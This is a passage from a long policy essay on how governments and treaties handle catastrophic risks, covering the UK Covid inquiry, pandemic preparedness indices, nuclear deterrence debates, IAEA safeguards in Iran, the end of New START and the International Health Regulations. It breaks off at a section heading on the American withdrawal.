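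Britain had too few Covid-19 tests to show ministers how far the virus had spread, and ministers also heard that the country was ready. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave colleagues a false impression of his department's ability to cope, and that its most senior official, Chris Wormald, failed to correct it. SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, was also working outside its usual role. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) notes that governments had used it for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022.

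The UK government advised people to reduce their contacts on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. It cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48 per cent of deaths in the first wave. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, and because it stops in July, it does not account for people who would have avoided infection in the spring but died in a later wave.

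The government's record in the autumn is harder to excuse, because by then it had better data, more tests and ample warning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* contrasts England, where weak restrictions let the virus spread until a second national lockdown in November, with Scotland, which quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Both started with the same 2011 strategy, so the difference came from how fast their governments acted. But at the end of the year, all four UK governments responded too late to a more transmissible variant.

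### Why governments neglect warnings

One reason governments underprepare is the period over which officials assess risks. In 2018 health officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 per cent a year. If that risk is constant, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1.5 per cent over the six months that the ministerial committee on hazards considered, and 14 per cent over the five years that the national risk assessment covered. It is 46 per cent over the twenty years covered by a separate security assessment, but that assessment mostly left out infectious disease. A minister who expects to stay in the job for two years faces only a 6 per cent chance of a pandemic, and will probably leave office before any spending on preparation proves useful.

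Voters may make governments even less likely to prepare for catastrophes. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Short electoral cycles don't fully explain poor preparation, though. New Zealand holds elections every three years, more often than Britain, and had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person.

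Security institutions also pay more attention to enemies than to accidents and diseases. British planners distinguish deliberate "threats" from unintended "hazards". The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers created in 2010, concentrated on threats and left hazards to the sub-committee that stopped meeting in 2017. Hammond suggested that threats seem more alarming and easier to prevent. These impressions are a poor guide to the size of a risk, since officials already rated pandemic flu, a hazard, as the country's most serious civil emergency risk.

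Responsibility for hazards was also divided among departments. The health department led on pandemics, although a pandemic affects schools, borders and businesses too. Hammond's unit coordinated the other departments but had no authority over them. Participants in the inquiry called the charts of this system "spaghetti diagrams".

Secrecy kept warnings from people who could have used them. The government classified its full risk assessments and, from 2008, published a shorter register. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. Governments have good reason to hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but that reason doesn't apply to plans for a natural pandemic.

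Preparing for a danger that turns out to be mild can also weaken later preparations. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 caused 457 officially recorded deaths in the UK, and many of the stockpiles went unused. Hallett thinks the experience gave governments a false sense of security. She also warns against raising false alarms too often, because this makes people cynical and less willing to respond to a real emergency.

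Some of this has since changed. The 2022 risk assessment included broader pandemic scenarios, and the government held a large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a dashboard that tracks progress on the inquiry's recommendations. Publishing progress makes it harder to abandon the work unnoticed, as happened after Cygnus, but the work still needs staff to finish it.

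### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The British findings might reflect one country's failings. A better general test is the Global Health Security Index, which covers 195 countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, scoring each country on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, Britain second and New Zealand thirty-fifth.

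Early tests suggested that the scores were worthless or even misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with their scores on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, an expert review of a country's health defences that the WHO organises. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, the reverse of what was expected, though the correlations were weak (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the review). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that the index failed most of the published tests, several of which found the same reversal.

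Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between index scores and deaths per person reversed during the pandemic in the major EU countries and Britain. Higher scores went with more deaths early on (a correlation of 0.52), but the relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). One plausible explanation is that the virus reached well-connected, high-scoring countries first, and that these countries later vaccinated sooner. However, the study covered only a small group of similar countries.

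Official death counts are also misleading, because better-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose 1,000 people per million die in one country, which records 95 per cent of the deaths, and 1,500 per million die in another, which records 40 per cent. The official figures will be 950 and 600 per million, and the country with fewer deaths will appear to have done worse. Age distorts the comparison too, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

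*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and for differences in income. It compared death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means a 10 per cent higher index score was associated with fewer deaths.

| Death rate used | Ratio | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
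| Corrected for unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for unreported deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, although the interval extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect. The association was stronger after 100 days, at 16 per cent fewer deaths.

Not every study that corrects the data supports the index. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, estimated total infections, including unreported ones, and adjusted the fatality rate for age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either outcome. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. The index probably measures useful capacity, particularly for detecting disease early, but it cannot measure whether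 leaders will use that capacity in time or whether the public will cooperate. The top two countries both did badly on at least one of these.

### An American attempt to look at every hazard

The United States has tried to move away from planning for one familiar danger at a time. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Besides the risk assessment described earlier, the act requires the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to add to federal disaster plans a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. The government must then test the strategy in a national exercise.

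The government commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation, which published it in October 2024. RAND examined asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. It judged that overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, largely because of human activity. Because the assessment covers all six hazards, readers can compare them and look for measures that would help with several, such as emergency food supplies.

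An assessment does not oblige anyone to act on it, and the political direction changed when President Trump took office three months later, in January 2025. He said that he might abolish FEMA, the agency responsible for the strategy. In March he signed an executive order that gave states and local governments a larger role in preparedness and told officials to move from an "all-hazards approach" to a "risk-informed approach". The order also called for a national risk register, but one focused on infrastructure rather than human survival. The 2022 act remains law, but it requires a new assessment only every ten years, so a reluctant administration could ignore the last one for years.

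### What national governments did well

The same governments that prepared badly also did things that no international body could have done. Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, counts vaccines and treatments among the pandemic's successes, and notes that a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. Britain began giving people an effective Covid-19 vaccine within a year of its first case. Boad (2026), in *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”*, reports that Hallett cited an estimate that the pace of vaccination saved nearly half a million lives. By June 2022, about 87 per cent of people in the UK aged over 12 had received two doses, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*.

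Scientists and companies did much of this work, but governments paid for research, ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and delivered them through national health services. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid manufacturers to start production while trials were still running. Governments could take such financial risks because they can tax and borrow. They can also close borders and order people to isolate, which no international organisation has the authority to do.

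A few states also kept Covid-19 deaths very low before most of their people had been vaccinated. By the end of 2021, official deaths per million people were roughly 10 in New Zealand, 36 in Taiwan and 110 in South Korea, compared with over 2,000 in Britain. Under-reporting cannot explain gaps this large between places with good death registration.

Recent experience with epidemics helped South Korea and Taiwan prepare. After MERS, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. Hallett finds that officials in East Asia believed they could stop a virus with the right infrastructure, while the British strategy assumed that a virus could not be stopped.

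New Zealand had neither a serious SARS outbreak nor a MERS outbreak to learn from, and it too had planned mainly for flu. But it locked down earlier in its outbreak than Britain did. Both countries announced their lockdowns on 23 March 2020, when New Zealand had 102 confirmed cases and no deaths and Britain had already recorded more than 300 deaths.

Geography made this easier. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Britain is also an island, but it had much more international traffic, and genetic research later identified over a thousand separate introductions of the virus there in early 2020. Even if Britain had acted as early as New Zealand, it would have faced a harder task. But it could have done much better, because its delays also let the virus spread inside the country.

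These successes depended partly on other countries. New Zealand, Taiwan and South Korea kept infections low until vaccines arrived, but laboratories and companies abroad had developed most of the vaccines they used. Without those vaccines, the three would have had to keep their restrictions for years or accept many more deaths. COVID-19 killed at most about one in a hundred of the people it infected, whereas SARS killed about one in ten of its known cases and MERS about one in three. A virus as deadly as SARS or MERS that spread faster would leave governments less time to act, and each day's delay would lead to more deaths.

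## How far do deterrence and arms control prevent nuclear war?

A government has less than an hour to respond to a ballistic missile, compared with days or weeks for a fast-spreading virus. No country can reliably shoot down a large missile attack either, so safety from nuclear war depends mostly on prevention. Prevention now relies on deterrence between nuclear-armed states and on treaties that limit the number of weapons and the number of states that own them. Nine states hold about 12,000 warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

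Deterrence and arms control are in some tension, because deterrence works only if some states keep nuclear weapons, while arms control treaties are based on the idea that the world is safer with fewer weapons and fewer states that have them. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued for years over whether war would be less likely if more states had nuclear weapons.

### Waltz: fear makes governments careful

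In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Waltz argued that fear is enough to make leaders avoid nuclear war, even if they are not wise or well informed. Governments start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and they often misjudge this, as several did in 1914. A country that misjudges a conventional war may lose an army or a province, but a nuclear war could destroy its main cities within hours.

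He also thought that a small arsenal could deter a much larger one, since an attacker has to destroy all of it. Suppose a country has 20 hidden missiles, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one missile survives, and few leaders would take that gamble with their capital. (If a spy gave away every hiding place, the chances would no longer be independent and the country could lose all 20 together.)

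Waltz therefore saw little need for arms races and expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make wars rarer. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would probably make the Middle East more stable, because it would balance Israel's.

The historical record gives Waltz some support. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war. The deadliest fighting between two of them was probably at Kargil in 1999, when Pakistan sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir and India drove them back. India's government told its air force not to cross that line, which looks like the caution he predicted. But Pakistan's generals may have felt free to send the troops because they thought their new nuclear weapons would deter a large Indian response.

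### Sagan: organisations make mistakes

Sagan did not think that leaders wanted nuclear war, but he objected that military organisations, rather than leaders, handle the weapons. These organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and tend to hide their mistakes. In a 1995 book that he and Waltz wrote as a debate, Sagan set out three requirements for stable deterrence: a state must not attack a rival to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, both sides must build forces that can survive a first strike, and their arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. He thought that armed forces without strong civilian control would often fail to meet these requirements.

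Sagan studied the third requirement in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are hard to avoid when a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to correct an error. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each device can also fail.

One of Sagan's examples is a B-52 bomber that crashed near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The Air Force had sent it to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, commanders could tell an attack from a technical fault. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, and might well have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

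### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. The headquarters moved its testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false warnings in one week.

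On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and radar operators had seen nothing. He was right, and investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and its leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack.

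These cases support Sagan's account of how failures begin. The 1979 alarm came from a training exercise, which was supposed to make the system safer, and fixing one fault did not prevent the next. The cases also give Waltz some support, because the people involved knew what a mistaken launch would mean and looked for reasons to doubt their screens. Nobody ordered an attack, and Petrov could not have launched one himself.

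But in 1979 the officers had several independent sources of data, whereas in 1983 a great deal depended on one man's judgement in a few minutes. Neither alarm came during open fighting between the superpowers, when officers would have found an attack more believable. Waltz's own argument suggests that having forces that can survive a first strike is a precaution against acting on a false alarm, because it lets a government wait until it knows whether a warning is real.

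### From near misses to a probability

Near misses show how nuclear war could start but are much less informative about how likely it is. Suppose there have been k serious false alarms, each with a probability q of leading to war. If the alarms were independent, the chance that at least one would have led to war is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With ten alarms, this is about 10 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and 65 per cent if q is 10 per cent.

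We do not know q. Ten alarms that all ended peacefully are compatible with any value from zero to about 26 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. We do not know k either, partly because governments keep some incidents secret and partly because writers disagree about what counts as a near miss. A false alarm is evidence of a working system if several independent checks would have caught it, but of luck if a single person happened to catch it. Most incidents fall between these two cases, so a long list of them does not by itself prove that deterrence is about to fail.

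Waltz's evidence, the absence of nuclear war since 1945, has the same weakness. Sagan seems to have the better argument about the spread of nuclear weapons, since each new nuclear state adds warning systems, crews and routines that can fail, and may not have the money to make them reliable.

### How inspectors check a state

The main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

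IAEA inspectors check the first promise. They have to work with what the state declares and lets them see, because they do not own or run the plants. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or run them.

First, the state signs a safeguards agreement, declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants. It then keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does of money. At regular intervals the operator measures what is actually there, and inspectors check the figures:

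material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A plant that starts with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150 should have 1,050 left. If the operator finds 1,046, 4 kilograms are missing. The gap may be due to theft or only to measurement error. The agency compares it with the expected error and with the "significant quantity", roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

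Accounting alone cannot show that no plutonium is missing from a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved the material between visits. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and it is hard to restore after a gap because inspectors cannot record the missing period afterwards.

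This system was much better at checking declared material than at finding secret plants. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had visited regularly.

In 1997 the agency's board responded by approving the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

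If inspectors find a serious problem, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports it to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors, which can refer the state to the UN Security Council. The Council's response depends on politics. It imposed sanctions on Iran after the board referred the country in 2006, but took no action after the board referred Syria in 2011.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

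In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record of limiting their spread impressive by historical standards. But the weapons might have spread slowly even without the treaty, because states that never wanted them lose little by renouncing them.

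An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 80 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted. All 80 join a treaty, along with 4 of the 20. The treaty has no effect, and half of the tempted states, members and non-members alike, start a weapons programme. The treaty still looks extremely effective, because only 2 of the 84 members (2 per cent) start a programme, compared with 8 of the 16 non-members (50 per cent).

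Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining or rejecting other treaties to estimate its underlying preferences, then compared NPT members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Sceptics can answer that a state's record on other treaties may reveal little about whether it secretly wants a bomb. They also point to other reasons for restraint. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to give up their nuclear programmes. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in 2000 that he could think of no country that had wanted nuclear weapons and stopped because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all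 pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty.

Still, the treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of outside pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure, and inspections then let the United States check its compliance. The treaty probably reduced proliferation by giving states a common rule and evidence of violations, but it would have achieved much less without powerful governments willing to act on that evidence.

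Those governments can also misuse nonproliferation to justify war. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

### What inspectors can still see in Iran

Iran is the hardest current case. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the IAEA estimated that before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would probably have to enrich it further to make practical weapons.

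On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes how Israel began a bombing campaign that day, which the United States later joined, and the visit never took place. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

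Access improved for a while, and by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, though not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only one site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

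The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran blames the countries that attacked it. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador as complaining that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. According to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances. Iran has some reason to fear that an inspection report could help an enemy choose targets. But its safeguards agreement is still binding, and it is withholding more about its uranium than it needs to in order to protect buildings.

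The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, so Iran can probably produce much less enriched uranium than before. But they also left other governments knowing less about the material Iran had already made. To judge how close Iran is to a bomb, those governments now have to rely mainly on spies and satellites, which may miss a small workshop.

Referring Iran to the Security Council would add little. The IAEA already sends its reports on Iran to both the Council and its own board, as its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows. The Council's permanent members include the United States, which bombed Iran, and Russia and China, which have opposed further sanctions.

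### A third failed review conference

Iran also divided the NPT's members at their four-week review conference in New York in the spring of 2026. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

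Agreement at the NPT review conference would not have achieved much, because the treaty's five nuclear-armed members had already weakened the draft. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes how they removed any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. The draft also lost a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

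The treaty and all its obligations remain in force after a failed conference. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed declaration, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But the treaty could weaken over time. States without nuclear weapons accepted a permanent restriction partly in return for disarmament. If the nuclear-armed states stop even promising to negotiate, some of the others may conclude that the bargain no longer holds.

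States can reach agreement despite wars. Chatham House points to the 1985 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus, although superpower arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor four years earlier.

### New START and the three-sided rivalry

The United States and Russia have most of the world's nuclear weapons. Until 2026, the New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers. *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of expert views from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that inspectors made 18 visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Satellite images can show the number of silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries.

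The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This promise reduced the danger of false alarms, because an officer whose early-warning satellite went blank had less reason to suspect an attack.

Verification of New START ended well before its limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally suspended them in 2022 and its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but without inspections, and President Trump declined. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that a week after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The association's Daryl Kimball writes that the two largest nuclear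 arsenals are under no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

Not everyone regrets the end of New START. Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues in *Three Truths About the End of New START* that the treaty suited the politics of 2010 better than those of today. Since then, by her figures, China has increased its intercontinental missiles by 88 per cent and Russia its submarine-launched missiles by more than 20 per cent, while the United States has reduced both types. The treaty did not cover China or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Williams wants a more varied and somewhat larger American arsenal and a new approach to arms control. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed by CFR, also favours a modest increase, because American forces have more targets to cover as China's arsenal grows.

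Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, replies in the same CFR collection that Russia and China would probably respond with increases of their own. Simple arithmetic supports her prediction. If three rivals have arsenals A, B and C, and each wants at least as many weapons as the other two combined, then A must be at least B + C, B at least A + C, and C at least A + B. Adding these requirements together shows that the total would have to be at least twice itself, which is impossible unless all three have no weapons. Otherwise, at least one rival will fall short of its goal and may keep building.

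How much this matters depends on what deterrence requires. Long assumes that American forces must be able to hit a growing list of military targets. If Waltz was right that a modest force is enough as long as it can survive an attack, the United States does not need to match Russia and China combined. Percentages can also mislead, since China started from a much smaller arsenal. Williams's point about coverage is stronger, because a treaty that leaves out a fast-growing arsenal and a whole class of weapons does less each year to limit the danger. But that is a better reason to add to the old limits than to let them lapse before anything has replaced them.

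### Have three-way talks begun?

As of early December 2026, China, Russia and the United States have announced a dialogue but have not started negotiating limits on their nuclear arsenals. Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep American cuts would be hard for him.

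Russian officials have given mixed signals since then. The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Five days later, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would continue the work and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

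Earlier attempts at talks are not encouraging. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China met with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023 but declined a second meeting, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT have had their own forum since 2010, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that it has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament.

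The one small change in Shenzhen was that Xi, in his published remarks, did not repeat China's traditional condition for arms control talks, which is that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. If he has dropped it, the three countries could discuss limits. Even if he has not, the United States and China could make false alarms less likely by agreeing to notify each other before they test long-range missiles. The United States and Russia already do this, and Russia and China have a similar agreement.

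## How far do international agreements protect against pandemics and biological weapons?

No international body has the right to enter and inspect a virus laboratory, or a hospital treating an unidentified illness, in the way that IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant and check its records. Countries rely instead on the International Health Regulations for outbreaks and the Biological Weapons Convention for deliberate attacks. The newer Pandemic Agreement has not yet taken effect.

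### How the health regulations work

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. A government must notify the WHO of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

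The 24-hour deadline starts only once officials have assessed the outbreak, so a government can delay its report by being slow to investigate. The WHO may therefore also use press reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the government about them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. In the regulations, "verification" means only that the government itself confirms what is happening. The WHO can offer to help investigate on the spot, but if the government refuses, the WHO can only tell other countries what it knows.

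The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The affected country can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. The regulations set no penalty for reporting an outbreak late or for ignoring the measures that the director-general recommends after a declaration.

Penalties might make governments report sooner, but governments already have a strong reason to stay silent: other countries may punish them for reporting. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. The regulations prohibit unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but the WHO cannot enforce that rule either.

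### From December 2019 to March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the hardest test of these rules so far. At its members' request, the WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review what had gone wrong. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the panel. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) gives a chronology of the pandemic's first three months.

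Detection of COVID-19 worked fairly well. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan noticed a group of unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and on 30 December the city's health authority warned its hospitals. The WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a disease-monitoring website, an enquiry by Taiwan's health agency and a public bulletin that the WHO's China office had spotted. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

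Three later delays had different causes.

| Dates in 2020 | What happened | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 January | A Chinese laboratory had sequenced almost the whole virus, but no sequence was public | 9 days | China's government |
| 22 to 30 January | The WHO's expert committee was split, so the director-general did not yet declare an emergency | 8 days | The rules and the WHO's caution |
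| 30 January to 11 March | Most governments waited until the WHO used the word "pandemic" | 41 days | Governments around the world |

The Chinese government ordered laboratories not to publish their findings without permission. Chinese experts did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, the day a WHO team first reached Wuhan.

The Independent Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", because officials have to work through confidentiality rules and formal thresholds while the virus spreads. It also criticised the WHO's practice of basing its advice on the balance of evidence. With a new respiratory virus, the WHO could have told countries to assume that people were infecting one another until evidence showed otherwise.

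But most of the lost time came after the alarm. On 30 January there were 98 known cases outside China, in 18 countries, and the expert committee said it was still possible to stop the virus by finding and isolating cases. By 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. If infections double every five days when nobody acts, an eight-day delay multiplies them by 2^(8/5), or about 3, and a 41-day delay by 2^(41/5), or about 290. The early days still mattered, since a small outbreak in one city is much easier to contain, but a faster declaration would have achieved little if governments had still waited until March.

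The governments that waited had some excuse. On 30 January the committee recommended no travel restrictions, yet the panel later listed the failure to impose them among the main shortcomings of the response, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. However, the committee had asked for testing, isolation and contact tracing, and most countries neglected these too. A few governments, with the same information as the rest, acted before they had a confirmed case.

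### What the 2024 amendments changed

The panel wanted the WHO to be able to send investigators quickly and publish their findings immediately. According to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*, Clark said that "sensitivities about sovereignty" should not delay a warning about a new pathogen. World Politics Review objected that the panel had offered no way to make states comply.

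The WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024 but did not give the organisation a right to investigate. The main change was a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in several countries. Governments had complained in 2020 that the existing declaration did not make the danger clear. The members rejected a proposal for an earlier, lower-level alert, which would have done more to shorten a delay like that of January 2020.

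Each country must also name one authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of member states will discuss how well countries are carrying them out, but it cannot penalise anyone. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger body. Developing countries obtained a commitment to fairness and a mechanism to help them find money, but not the new fund they had asked for.

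The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in the eleven countries that had rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that they first needed parliamentary approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. The American rejection reversed the position of the Biden administration, which had started the process in 2022 by proposing its own amendments.

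The amended regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, so the Trump administration was wrong to warn that the changes could lead to lockdowns ordered by the WHO. A better objection is that countries have little time to reject amendments before becoming bound by them. In 2022 the members cut this period from eighteen months to ten, which is short for a parliament to debate a new international obligation. A country that rejects the changes merely to gain time creates uncertainty about which rules apply where.

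### The American withdrawal

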